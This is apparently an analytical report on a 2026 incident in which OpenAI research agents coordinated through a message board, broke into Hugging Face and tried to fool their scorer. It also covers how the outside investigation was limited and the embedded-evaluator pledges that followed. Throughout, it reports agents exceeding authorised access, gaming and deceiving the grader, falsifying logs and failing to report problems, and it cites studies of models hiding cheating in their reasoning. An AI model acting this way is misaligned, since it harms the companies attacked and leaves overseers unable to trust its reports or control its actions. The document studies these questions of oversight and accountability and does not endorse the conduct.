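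Evidence from outside the transcripts gives some support to the finding that no agent actually raised the alarm. If a warning had reached a person, that person should have some trace of it, and OpenAI's account of how it discovered the activity begins with a monitoring tool rather than a warning from an agent.

An analysis agent summarised why the few agents that considered reporting did nothing. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, including one that wrote "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board.

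The lack of a reporting channel partly excuses the agents' failure to report problems, since an agent working alone in a test has no user to write to. But many of these agents had found a way onto the internet, and at least one had access to a working email account and considered using it to ask for a dataset. A developer could test how much the missing channel mattered by giving agents a simple tool for reporting problems and counting how many use it.

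The same arithmetic is less helpful for judging whether agents deceived humans. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and fairly weak signs of such deception, and OpenAI's researchers told them that OpenAI's own monitoring, still under way, had found nothing notable. But a few serious cases would matter even if they were a tiny share of the runs, and a search this unreliable could miss them. The evidence is good enough to show that agents didn't routinely plan to deceive people, but not to rule out serious attempts.

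### What the chain of thought shows about motive

A chain of thought is good evidence of what an agent had noticed. If an agent writes that its user authorised only the test server, it has noticed that limit, whatever it does next. The reasons it gives for its actions are weaker evidence of why it acted, because a model can leave out what influenced it or give a reason that made little difference.

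In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions, then measured how often the models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. These were much older models, and they could have used a hint without writing anything down. The July agents had to keep track of complicated plans over days, which would be harder to do without writing some of the plan down.

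In AISI's study of cheating, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run, the model could answer that an attack would harm a real person and then carry on with it. So readers can't rule out a motive because an agent didn't mention it, or assume that an agent will act on its correct statements about right and wrong.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its intentions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to keep cheating while hiding the intention.

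The July reasoning was probably more candid than this. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and the agents' reasoning seemed to show oddly little concern that the scorer might read it. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Agents that aren't writing for a reader have less incentive to disguise their reasoning, but the reasons they state could still be incomplete.

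This matters most for words such as "altruistic", which describe the text but don't by themselves establish a motive. A model trained on many accounts of people helping their colleagues can produce the language of teamwork without having anything like concern for others. An agent could also be strongly disposed to help others and never use the word.

It isn't certain that the agents used the word "altruistic". OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest, including every passage in their report that contains the word. Two of these passages look like different paraphrases of the same original. The agent may well have written "altruistic", but a reader can't conclude much from the choice of word. The reasoning was also so compressed that the investigators sometimes had to guess at its meaning, and in one case they were too unsure to print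 even a paraphrase.

Mother Jones quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by agents' "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. The phrase comes from the recruit that hesitated because it had a very large budget left. Its full reasoning in the raw text was less noble: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent's behaviour is better evidence than what it wrote beforehand. If it spoils its own run to give others information, it has helped them. To learn whether it did so because it wanted to help, a researcher would need to change what the agent stood to lose, or remove the messages that pressed it to volunteer, and see whether it still volunteered.

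### Why nobody can repeat the events

No outsider can run that experiment on the main model. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July. In a public update three days later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The investigators arrived the following evening and never got to question the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

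Locking the model away was a sensible response to a break-in at another company, but it prevented the most useful follow-up, which was for outside investigators to run the model themselves. According to The Decoder, METR was recommending at about the same time that outside experts investigating serious incidents be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model behind most of the attack, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

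AISI's researchers could replay Mythos 5's attack because the model was still available. They learned that the attack didn't depend on a mistake about who was real, which they couldn't have established by reading the records alone. A similar replay at OpenAI could start just before a volunteer agreed to risk its run. If agents with a good chance of passing still volunteered, the case for real generosity would be much stronger.

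Even with access to the model, nobody could reproduce the July events exactly, because tens of thousands of agents were running at once, a few chance discoveries set the direction for hundreds of them, and their final target was a live company. Repeated trials in a closed environment could show how often agents start a board or join an attack, but the details would differ each time.

OpenAI writes in its August report that it moved the model's saved versions from where its researchers had kept them into restricted storage. It could therefore still allow a supervised experiment on machines with no outside connection. Until it does, researchers can replay only the Sol runs, and Sol made up about 5% of the attackers.

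## Who controls what is published, and what outside investigation adds

OpenAI restricted access to its research model, which limits what anyone can still learn from it. The company also had considerable influence over what the outside investigators could ask in August and what they could publish.

### The terms of the August investigation

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would examine the models' behaviour, and that their work would inform its own technical report. The agreement reached that day gave Wijk and colleagues two days at OpenAI's offices. They returned at the company's invitation on 5 and 6 August, when they followed up questions about how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, and on 15 and 16 August, when they worked through a fuller set.

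The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions in METR's general proposal for investigating such incidents, published a day earlier. Three more topics from that proposal were left for later: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

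Answers on those three topics could have damaged OpenAI the most, while the answer to the question it added could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The choice may still have been sensible, because METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and nobody could have traced a model's training history in two days.

The agreement also ruled out assessing how far the break-in went, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI set the review period, which ran from 26 June, when OpenAI says a model first gained administrator control of the package store, to 13 July, the last day of the attack. That excluded the training runs in which agents first wrote to one another, and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The review also did not cover whether agents had used the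 message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

Within these limits, OpenAI cooperated well. The investigators spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, and the company let them process 400 million tokens of text a minute, up from 40 million. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on the company to find what they requested. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

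### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but it agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. When OpenAI cut something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers what kind of information was missing. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR used almost the same sentence in its May survey of four companies.

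The statement gives readers some protection. If OpenAI had insisted on deleting an important finding without acknowledgement, the investigators could have changed or omitted the statement, and attentive readers would have noticed.

The acknowledged cuts include some figures and some context about how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version. Readers therefore can't check the investigators' claims against the more than 70 passages left out.

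OpenAI also gave feedback on other matters, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They say they stand by their substantive claims.

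The footnote damages the investigators' own standing, which is a good reason to believe it. The pressure probably affected emphasis more than facts. In a personal post, Cotra called the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but the joint report's main findings contain nothing so stark. The difference could also exist because three authors had to agree on one text. Either way, the report's counts and quotations deserve more trust than its tone, including its praise for the "excellent precedent" OpenAI had set.

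### Admissions that cost something

OpenAI has reasons to play the incident down, because it has to keep customers, satisfy regulators and defend itself against a lawsuit. But in its report, OpenAI also urges other organisations to adopt more AI for their defence. It sells such AI, and an alarming incident strengthens the case for adopting it.

Because the bias can run either way, it helps to ask how likely the company would be to make a statement if it weren't true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would make a damaging admission 50% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. The company is then 50 times as likely to make the admission if it is true, so a reader who started at even odds should end up about 98% confident in it. If the company would make a flattering claim 95% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, the ratio is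 only about 2.4, and the same reader should end up about 70% confident.

The most clearly damaging admission in OpenAI's report is that its staff recognised the message board on 27 June and let the test continue. The evidence was in the company's own records, so OpenAI could probably have withheld it. News outlets predictably focused on the company's failures, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

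OpenAI's statement that training reinforced unauthorised contact between agents also goes against the company's interest, because it attributes part of the problem to the company's own methods. Its explanation, that the habit grew out of teamwork training, is more favourable to OpenAI. Readers can accept the admission and still want outside evidence for the explanation.

An admission is weaker evidence of a company's honesty if the truth was about to come out anyway. When OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement and found the address of OpenAI's package store, so staying silent might not have protected OpenAI for long.

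| OpenAI's claim | Effect on OpenAI's reputation | Support from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | Harmful, though it also shows the models' skill | Strong, from Hugging Face's logs |
| Staff recognised the message board on 27 June and let the test run | Harmful | None |
| Training reinforced unauthorised contact between agents | Harmful | None |
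| Impossible tasks helped to cause the behaviour | Helpful | Good, from the transcripts and the estimate by ExploitGym's makers |
| Production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe | Helpful | Weak. Wijk and colleagues think the hacking filters would probably have blocked many actions, but did not test this |
| The incident didn't affect customer data or products | Helpful | Limited. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings |

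The two claims about staff and training have no outside support, but they are more believable than the claims about safeguards and customer data, because OpenAI had little to gain by making them up.

### What Hugging Face could see for itself

Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, is the most independent evidence in the case. It came five days before OpenAI named itself, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so Hugging Face can't have tailored its account to OpenAI's.

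OpenAI contributed to the later timeline, but Forlini notes that it includes lines of code and other evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text.

Command logs are much weaker evidence of an agent's motives than of its actions. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The logs can support that account because they show which commands the agent ran, but they can't show why it ran them.

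Hugging Face isn't a neutral party either. OpenAI is one of its customers, and in October Anthropic announced that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about working as an evaluator. More importantly, nothing on Hugging Face's servers could show what OpenAI's staff knew in June or what its models had learned in training.

### What the outside investigators changed

The outside report's biggest correction to OpenAI's account is its finding that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find or steal solutions at Hugging Face. It mentions attempts to trick the grader but doesn't give them as the reason for the attack. A days-long project to deceive the scorer is more worrying than stealing answers, which is a familiar kind of cheating. Without the outside report, the public would have had only OpenAI's milder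 account.

The two reports also seem to disagree about falsified records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read, while Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of their transcripts. Both could be right if the graders and monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI handed over. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and weren't tasked with checking its claims, so nobody resolved the difference in advance.

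Their report also gives the public far more of the agents' own words. Forlini complains that OpenAI left out the messages its staff had shown at the Black Hat conference. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI does quote the note from May, a request for a missing file. However, its other example of a message is hypothetical.

Neither report includes the full prompt. ExploitGym comes with standard templates that a company can use as they are or change, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about this. The investigators' second question was about the prompt, but their answer only summarized the rule about using the specified flaw.

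### METR's proposal and the example of accident boards

METR had proposed a more ambitious investigation on 28 July. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the company's planned remedies would deal with it.

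The table compares the proposal with the August investigation.

| METR's proposal | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
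| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove some of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can come first, to give the public basic facts quickly. By that standard, the August investigation was a good start. It established what the agents did during one week but could not explain where the behaviour came from.

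Transport accident boards can investigate whether or not the company wants them to, a power that METR's proposal lacks. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand documents and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers take part because they understand their own aircraft, but the board decides what to examine and writes the findings.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body with similar powers for serious AI incidents. The body could bring in groups such as METR. They accept that the Hugging Face attack was less severe than a plane crash, but say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined it had OpenAI's consent.

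A board of this kind would largely remove the problem in METR's footnote, because investigators who don't need an invitation have less reason to worry about not being invited back. The board could also order a company to run a locked-away model under supervision.

However, METR's proposal depends on companies recording their own incidents, and compulsory investigation could discourage this. A company may record fewer incidents if it expects each record to bring in a federal investigator. A board would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. METR counted 44 at four companies in its spring survey, and California mentions 80 at OpenAI in its lawsuit.

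### Whether a company has to tell anyone

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all deal with incident reporting by AI developers. The July attack is a difficult case for any such law because it began in an internal test, involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and caused no reported injuries. A reporting duty limited to products on the market would not cover it, nor would one limited to incidents causing deaths or very large losses. A duty to report any loss of control over a model would cover it, unless the law exempted tests. Even if the law required a report, the public might learn nothing from it if it went to a regulator confidentially.

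IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October. California's suit might make more of OpenAI's internal records public. But the court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law without finding out how a model learned to leave notes for other agents. Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

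### What became of the September pledges

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also want evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm.

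Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, didn't fit these conditions well. Anthropic announced the choice in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same day as the letter. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly.

Editorial control was soon in dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

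Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. That is close to the arrangement in August.

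Protecting trade secrets can conflict with investigating a model, because an investigator may need those secrets to explain the model's behaviour. How OpenAI trained its research model is commercially valuable information, and it is also the most important thing outsiders don't know about what happened in July.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

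OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring.
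- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Some of these terms are clearly better than those in the August agreement. The work lasts much longer and covers training, which was excluded in August. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Zvi, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

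The rules on publishing what staff say are tighter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap, since anyone investigating why staff let the June test continue would probably want to start with those messages. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can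 ask to speak to employees who aren't already approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Assessors also need employees who feel able to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni writes that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, longer visits and more documents won't fully make up for what staff don't tell assessors.
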